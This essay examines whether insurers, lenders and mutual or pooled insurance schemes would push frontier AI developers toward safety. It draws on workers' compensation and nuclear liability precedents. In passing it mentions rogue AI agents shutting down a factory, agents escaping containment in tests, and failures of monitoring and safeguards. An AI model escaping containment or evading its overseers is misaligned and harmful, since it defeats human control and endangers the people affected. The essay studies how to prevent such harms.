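Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, claims average $10 million a year and rarely exceed $20 million. If all the errors come from one fault in a model that every business uses, the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion.

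In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few shared models was the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. Kalinich also says, in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, that the industry could not absorb a thousand simultaneous losses from a failure at a model supplier. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that reinsurers worry such failures could spread across industries and borders.

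This is a reason for insurers to leave the market, but it could also make them want common standards. When a developer repairs a shared model, everyone who adopts the new version benefits. In the example, suppose a $5 million repair would remove the fault and prevent $10 million of expected losses a year. Each business would save only $10,000 a year, too little to justify paying for the repair. An insurer that covered all of them would save the full $10 million, so it would be willing to pay. If five insurers each covered a fifth of the businesses, each would save $2 million a year, so they would have reason to share the cost or to ask for a rule that made the developer pay. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could also fund "circuit-breakers" to stop failures spreading between AI agents.

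Excluding such losses costs insurers less than preventing them. But as Trout and colleagues point out, the exclusion is hard to enforce without detailed logs, because to refuse a claim an insurer has to trace the error to the supplier's model. Insurers therefore have a reason to demand good records even if they don't cover the fault, and investigators could use those records to prevent similar faults.

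Insurers cannot use policy exclusions to avoid the risks of the models they use themselves. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that an error in a shared model could affect several insurers' calculations at once, and that losing access to one could delay claims payments at several companies. Insurers therefore have a direct interest in whether these models are accurate and available, but much less in whether they could help somebody build a weapon.

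### Customers and strangers

Competition encourages developers to fix faults that customers notice. Trout argues that a company that stopped its models inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals, whereas reducing a rare danger to outsiders brings no such reward. He cites a survey in which about 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer respondents said it should have "much more" priority. He takes this as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular, although the survey measured experts' opinions, not developers' spending.

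Some customers will also be victims. A bank that uses an AI model could lose money when criminals use the same model to attack it. Switching to a safer supplier would not protect the bank, because the criminals could keep using the old supplier's model. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for this kind of safety, but they have a reason to support a law that binds every developer. Large banks might lobby for one, since each has a lot to lose. Small businesses would probably leave the lobbying to others.

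### Do insurers, lenders and cloud companies want AI to slow down?

Insurers profit from AI's growth through their investments, as they do with fossil fuels. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, after ChatGPT's launch. Suppose an insurer holds $12 billion of AI-related shares and a strict safety rule would cut their value by 5 per cent. The insurer would lose $600 million at once, probably far more than the rule would save it in claims.

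The calculation changes if growth depends on public trust. Suppose a disaster would halve the value of the same shares, costing the insurer $6 billion, and the rule would cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 5 percentage points. The rule would be worth $300 million a year, and the insurer would recover its $600 million in about two years. Trout and colleagues think a disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if frightened businesses stopped using AI and insurers withdrew. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that investors with holdings across the whole economy should want to prevent such a disaster.

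Lenders have more reason to be cautious than shareholders. A bank that finances a data centre earns the agreed interest however well AI does, but can lose the whole loan if the borrower fails. Lenders can also increase the effect of insurers' decisions, because loan agreements often require insurance. After the September 2001 attacks, some construction projects stopped because developers could not get the terrorism cover their loans required. But a rule limiting the training of powerful models could leave a data centre half empty, so its lender may prefer security rules to limits on growth.

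Cloud companies have a similar conflict. They rent computing power to AI developers and could refuse to serve a reckless one, but they would lose a large customer. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop AI, so they are producers rather than third parties. They might welcome security rules that their data centres already met, since smaller competitors might struggle to comply.

The nuclear industry's history supports the argument about trust, but it also shows that a shared reputation can give companies a reason to hide danger as well as to reduce it. American plant operators began inspecting each other's plants only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they realised that one careless company could ruin the reputation of all of them. Trout credits the body they created for these inspections with substantially raising safety standards. But plant owners also pressed the operator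 of Three Mile Island to settle a lawsuit against the reactor's manufacturer, because damaging information about both companies was coming out.

### Few developers and little time

A few developers control the leading models, and businesses that depend on those models may be reluctant to offend the developers. Callander's argument about growing industries suggests that the developers' political power will increase too. But regulators would have only a few companies to supervise, and buyers who cannot change supplier have more reason to want a law.

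The speed of change is probably a bigger difficulty. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year insurance policy and 64-fold in two years. By contrast, 13 years passed between the New York fire underwriters' first wiring rules and the founding of the laboratory that tested electrical products for insurers.

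Insurers can avoid starting again with each model by covering a developer's operations as a whole and reassessing them after major changes, such as a large new training run, as Weil suggests. A law on reporting serious incidents would not need rewriting for each model either. Faster development also lets developers learn from experience sooner. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI developers take about eight months to build a system, release it and learn from its use, compared with about ten years for cars. But this would not make trade associations or legislatures act more quickly.

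### If the developer cannot pay

Liability insurers have a smaller stake in AI harms because courts have not yet settled when developers must pay for the harm their models cause, and because that harm could exceed what a developer owns. In 2025, Trout thought the technology giants could pay $20 billion in damages but many start-ups could not, though he warned that the start-ups' finances were volatile. Even the giants, then worth a few trillion dollars each, could not have paid for a disaster as costly as COVID-19.

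However, a developer's inability to pay can increase the stake of the victims' own insurers. Suppose a rogue agent shuts down a factory whose insurer pays $30 million for lost business. If the insurer can recover the money from the developer, the accident costs it little. If the developer is bankrupt or a court finds it blameless, the insurer bears the loss and has more to gain from a rule to prevent the next accident.

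Trout doubts that frontier developers' inability to pay for accidents is the main problem. He does not expect the heads of OpenAI or xAI to behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share does more to make them neglect catastrophic risks.

### Which obstacles are new?

| Obstacle | Earlier parallel | What may be different about AI |
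|---|---|---|
| Damage far above the policy limit | The Brockton boiler explosion, nuclear accidents | The worst damage could be worldwide |
| Little loss history | Satellites, nuclear reactors | The technology changes within months |
| One fault, many claims | Windows and large cloud services | One model does many kinds of work, so a fault can affect many types of insurance |
| Harm to strangers | Lead in petrol | Little |
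| Third parties profit from growth | Insurers' investments in fossil fuels | AI may make up more of their investments |
| Few, powerful producers | American carmakers | Their customers may come to depend on them for much more of their work |
| Unsettled liability | Asbestos | AI's part in the harm may be invisible |
| Extinction | No ordinary commercial product | Nobody could claim or pay |

Most of these obstacles are old. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could also cost more than the whole industry could pay. American law caps what nuclear companies owe after an accident, but the paper points out that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

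Leung and colleagues may overstate how new the problem of shared models is, since cyber insurers already faced a version of it with Windows. The risk of extinction and the speed of change more clearly distinguish AI from earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons could also destroy civilisation, but governments own them and no company sells them to the public. The obstacles that earlier technologies also posed did not always prevent third parties from acting, and car insurers, for example, overcame powerful carmakers.

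### Could preventing small harms also prevent large ones?

Insurers might reduce catastrophic risks without intending to, if small and large harms have the same causes. Weil argues that tighter security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents would reduce both. He cites the Hugging Face breach, which happened because safeguards were weakened and containment failed, and he expects the gravest scenarios to involve the same failures. Trout is more cautious, arguing that preventing lesser catastrophes reduces the risk of extinction only to the extent that the two are related.

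The argument is convincing for containment but much weaker for other precautions. A developer could stop its chatbots from inventing discounts without making its models less useful to someone designing a weapon. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse. More reliable agents could even increase the danger if businesses respond by giving them more power and checking their work less often.

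The available evidence suggests that an insurer could see its customers' everyday AI errors become rarer while the worst possible accident becomes more severe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compared indexes of AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. Over a similar period, the worst losses from a single incident appear to have grown, from invented refund policies to lawsuits over deaths. The data are noisy and combine very different harms.

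A better test would track the effects of specific precautions. When an insurer first requires stronger containment, researchers could measure whether its customers' agents become less likely to escape in demanding tests, compared with agents at similar companies without that requirement. They could also check whether developers with fewer ordinary claims do better in tests for dangerous abilities. If claims and test results were unrelated, insurers' work on everyday losses would do little to prevent catastrophe.

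Investigating near misses could show whether the safeguards that fail in minor incidents also fail in serious ones. American anaesthetists and their insurers did something similar after malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s. They pooled and studied claims, and the insurers charged lower premiums for safer practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 per cent. Other medical advances probably helped too. But the anaesthetists could study severe injuries directly, because many had already happened. With AI, researchers would have to learn from near misses, which the law often does not require companies to report.

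## Can law create parties with a stake in safety?

When too few organisations lose money from a hazard, a legislature can change who pays for the damage. American states did this for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and Congress did it for nuclear accidents in 1957. Both changes gave insurers a much larger stake in how carefully other companies worked.

### Paying for injuries whoever was to blame

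In 1900, a fatal accident cost an American employer very little. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys in which only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. An employer could usually defeat a claim by showing that the worker had been careless, had accepted the risk or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake.

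*Workers' compensation* laws removed these defences. The employer pays a fixed amount for almost any injury at work, and the worker gives up the right to sue for more. According to The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a death now cost a company a few thousand dollars instead of a few hundred, and some insurance premiums rose fivefold. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor estimate that payments to injured workers rose by 75 to 200 per cent as a share of payroll.

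Injury rates then fell sharply. American steelworkers suffered 80.8 injuries per million hours worked in 1907 and 9.7 in 1939. In cement, the rate fell from 97.0 in 1909 to 4.3 in 1939. Rates fell partly because workers changed jobs less often, and new workers have the most accidents. After allowing for this and for shorter hours, the historian Mark Aldrich credited safer technology and practices with halving injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But his estimate starts years after most states had changed their laws, so it doesn't measure the laws' effect.

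Fishback and Kantor come closer to measuring that. They found that fatal accident rates fell in manufacturing after the laws took effect but rose in coal mining. A likely reason is that a factory owner could fit guards to machines and watch how people used them, while coal miners worked underground with little supervision. The mine owner could do less to prevent accidents, and a miner whose family would now receive compensation had slightly less reason to work slowly and carefully.

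Insurers did not always reward safety. Some set premiums by industry alone, so a small factory gained nothing from being safer than its competitors until insurers began to consider its own record. Fishback notes elsewhere that most states let a company insure itself if it could prove it was solvent. Large companies often did so, and they led the safety movement. US Steel and DuPont had started safety programmes before the laws passed.

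### Who pays for a nuclear accident?

In the mid-1950s, insurers would not offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and power companies were unwilling to build reactors without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy the cover that was available, promised government money on top, and capped liability. Figures in *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* show that Congress has since changed who pays.

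| Damage to the public from one accident | Who paid in 1957 | Who pays in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Insurers, up to $60 million | Insurers, up to $500 million |
| Second layer | The federal government, up to $500 million | All reactor operators, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Anything more | Victims, unless Congress helped | Victims, unless Congress helps |

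With a 5 per cent surcharge on the operators' payments, the cap is now about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress created the operators' layer in 1975, and by November 1982 it had grown large enough to replace the government's promise for big reactors.

The second layer gives every operator a stake in every other operator's safety. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme pay $100 million per reactor. A careful company in Texas loses as much per reactor as the company in Ohio that caused the accident, so the Texas company has a good reason to want inspections in Ohio. But the Ohio company pays only a small part of the damage it caused, so it may take less care unless somebody is watching it.

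American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is one of several organisations that monitor nuclear plants, and the only seller of the first layer of insurance. Its engineers inspect plants, recommend changes and rate each site, and a poor rating raises the premium. Trout reports that these ratings broadly agree with the government regulator's findings. The pool was concerned about ordinary claims as well as meltdowns. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains that claims over routine radiation exposure were becoming a more realistic way for it to lose money.

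The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the plants themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator made operators carry this kind of cover to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The minimum is now $1.06 billion a site. The mutual's members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators inspect each other's plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a power company that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

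### Did the cap make operators careless?

A cap on liability could make an operator less careful, because the operator has no financial reason to prevent damage it will never have to pay for. Trout argues that this danger is smaller than it looks, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If the cap is well above the company's assets and the law also requires insurance, more money is available to pay claims than there would be with no cap and no insurance requirement.

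Three Mile Island partly supports him. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, so operators had a strong reason to avoid another such accident wherever Congress set the cap. However, the damage outside the plant was small. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage, about twelve times the present American cap. In an accident of that size, the cap would spare the American industry more than $180 billion.

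The cap would probably matter more for AI. A meltdown destroys the reactor operator's own plant, but an AI model can help someone cause a disaster and still work afterward. The developer might lose customers, but most of its other losses would come from liability. Trout would cap that liability too, to keep insurance affordable, but at a very high level. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

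### Two ways to make AI developers insure

Trout's later article compares a badly designed insurance requirement for AI with a better one.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Against what | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
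| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure and similar dangers |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a *captive* owned by the developer | Only financially strong insurers, and no captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for customers and do little to assess the risk in advance. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own, so no new party would have a stake in safety. If Google's captive paid a claim, Google's shareholders would lose the money, just as they would have without insurance.

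Trout's ban on captive insurers goes further than either precedent. The nuclear statute, as published by OpenJurist, allows self-insurance, though operators have always bought insurance instead. US Steel's record suggests that a company can insure itself and still take safety seriously. But US Steel could afford to pay for its injuries, and it had enough of them to learn from. Neither would be true of an AI developer facing an unprecedented catastrophe.

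A different problem with the narrow mandate is that insurers may not want to sell the cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of it, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. At those rates, a developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. The operator of a site with one nuclear reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, so AI cover would cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar insured.

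Insurers typically aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims. At that rate, these prices would imply that they expect to lose the full $300 million once every 20 to 33 years. They probably think the risk is lower, in which case much of the price is a charge for uncertainty.

Trout expects the insurance market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, but there might be nobody willing to sell it. He proposes that governments encourage frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers don't.

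If the mutual had five equal members, a $2 billion claim would cost each developer $400 million, so each would have a reason to check on the others. Members could also lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators do with their institute. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and probably do more to prevent losses. But the companies that create the hazard would own it, so unlike the insurers in a pool, it would not be an interested third party.

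Neither would have much influence through price alone. Weil points out that the industry raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on it, a $30 million premium adds 0.3 per cent to that cost, and a safety discount would hardly persuade the developer to delay a model. The insurer would have more influence by refusing cover, because the developer could not legally operate without it. That threat would be credible only if the government would let a leading developer stop work. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. Trout worries more that a shortage of insurance could halt AI development.

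For damage above $2 billion, Weil suggests copying the nuclear operators' second layer. If one of five developers caused $20 billion of damage, the mutual would pay the first $2 billion and the five developers would split the rest, paying $3.6 billion each. This would give each developer a much stronger reason to watch the others, but the one that caused the damage would pay $3.6 billion instead of $18 billion, assuming it could have paid the full amount.

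### Verifiers who pay for their mistakes

Several American lawmakers have pursued a different idea, in which the state licenses private verifiers to check developers. Weil describes four measures from 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bill with support from both parties, reached the House of Representatives in July. It would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials.
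- California's S.B. 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. It failed.
- Connecticut passed a law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a trial scheme. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.
- Virginia told a state commission to study the idea.

Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, as companies do with other auditors. The state could take away a lenient verifier's licence, but to spot one it would need the expertise it hoped to get from verifiers. He would make the insurer the verifier. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require insurance, but he thinks an amendment could add that requirement.

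Suppose an auditor could win a $3 million contract by writing a lenient report that overlooks a fault. An insurer with $300 million at risk could win a similar premium by overlooking the same fault. But if the fault raises the yearly chance of a full claim by two percentage points, it costs the insurer an average of $6 million a year, so the insurer should turn the business down or insist on a repair. It could still hire the auditor to do the technical work, and would have good reason to want an honest report.

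This works only for losses that the insurer would pay. To address the more extreme risks, Weil would also make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. That helps if an insurer hides a failed test, but it is much harder to punish a bad estimate of a rare event. If an insurer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the true figure is 1 in 100, there is still about a 90 per cent chance of no disaster in ten years.

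### Ball's voluntary alternative

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would check whether developers meet a high standard of care. In return, people could not sue a participating developer under *tort* law, which covers most claims for injury and damage, over harm done by users who misused its models. Several private bodies would compete, each with its own methods.

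Ball argues that governments are unlikely to write good rules quickly enough, and that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Competing private bodies could try different approaches. They would oversee each developer as a whole, including models it uses only internally, so the scheme would not depend on a definition of a frontier model that soon goes out of date. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly. These are advantages over a fixed list of requirements.

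But the private body would not have to pay for the damage if a model it had certified helped somebody cause a disaster. It could lose its authorisation and its reputation, but only if the government noticed its mistakes.

The protection from lawsuits would also change who has a stake in safety. If criminals used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's insurer could not recover its payout from the developer. That insurer would therefore have more to gain from strict certification, while the developer and its liability insurer would have less. Yet the developer would choose the private body that certifies its model, and the hospital's insurer would have no say. Letting victims' insurers help choose that body would involve companies that lose money when a model is wrongly certified.

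### Could insurers price the risk?

Cyber insurers mostly failed to tell careful customers from careless ones, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same difficulty with AI. Trout largely accepts this, but replies that a government agency would have the same difficulty, because most of the experts work for the developers.

Weil also argues that crudely priced insurance can do some good. If an insurer bases the premium on a developer's size and the uses of its models, the developer at least pays more when it expands into riskier work. However, the developer could then lower its premium only by doing less, not by taking more care. Weil would have insurers consider training computation, safety tests and how widely a model is available, and charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. That would reward openness, provided the tests measure the right dangers.

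Nuclear insurers managed to rate individual plants, but they had dozens of similar plants to compare and a regulator's reports to check their ratings against. An AI insurer would have only a handful of developers, whose systems change within months. It might do better to insist on a few precautions it can verify, such as secure test environments, than to claim it can price each company's risk exactly.

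### Would insurers work to weaken liability?

A law that makes insurers pay for AI disasters also gives them a reason to lobby for smaller payments. Trout doubts that this would do much harm, because lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. European insurers' opposition to the AI Liability Directive suggests that he underestimates the problem. Nuclear operators and their suppliers also defended their liability cap for several decades, telling Congress that they would probably leave the industry without some limit.

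An insurer's policy limit affects which changes to liability law it would want. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion saves nothing if Congress caps a developer's liability at $20 billion, so the developer would have to lobby for that cap without the insurer's help. The insurer would care more about whether victims have to prove the developer was careless.

Trout himself warns that an insurer covering every frontier developer can keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one developer invents a better way to contain its agents, the shared insurer might prefer that it didn't spread, because once it became normal practice, victims could sue the other developers for not using it. Trout's remedy is *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was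 careless, as an employer does under workers' compensation.

### Would private checks replace public ones?

Lawmakers may see less need for a public regulator once private ones exist. For example, officials waited years for cyber insurers to gather data that a reporting law could have provided. It is less clear whether workers' compensation delayed workplace safety regulation. Congress did not create a national regulator until 1970, some sixty years after the first lasting state compensation laws, but state inspectors had been few and weak even before those laws.

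The nuclear industry avoided this problem. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the insurance pool's inspections as a supplement to those of the regulator and the operators' institute. A 1954 law gave the government a comprehensive role in regulating nuclear power three years before Congress arranged the insurance. Trout adds that private regulation often works better when companies fear that, if it fails, the government will step in.

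The AI proposals differ in how much expertise they would leave in government. Ball thinks a central government regulator is a poor choice for frontier AI, so his proposal is partly meant to replace one. Weil says officials could set the amount of cover and check that insurers are solvent without being experts on AI. But he also wants public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect, which would require experts. A government that relied on insurers for everything else might have trouble keeping those experts.

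### Would a created stakeholder ask for stronger rules?

In his 2024 paper, Trout expects a nuclear-style AI insurer to lobby for stricter regulation. As the only insurer, it would receive the whole benefit and would not have to persuade competitors to share the cost. However, his nuclear examples show insurers inspecting and advising, not winning tougher laws.

A single insurer might not lobby for safety regulation. If every frontier developer has to buy its policy, it can write its safety requirements into the contract, and developers could not switch to a less demanding insurer. Insurers in other industries want a law largely because their customers can switch. Several competing insurers would have more use for public rules, but each would also have more reason to leave the lobbying to the others.

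The single insurer would still benefit from rules for companies it doesn't insure. If it had to pay when somebody used a model to design a virus, it would gain from a law that made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. A mutual might also want the insurance requirement to cover more developers, though perhaps mainly because its owners would like their rivals to bear the same costs.

A legislature could require the insurer to give regulators its inspection reports, claims records and the reasons for its prices, which goes a little further than the disclosure Weil proposes. Regulators would then know which precautions the insurer demanded and which developers had resisted them, and could decide whether to turn any of those precautions into law even if the insurer didn't lobby for them.
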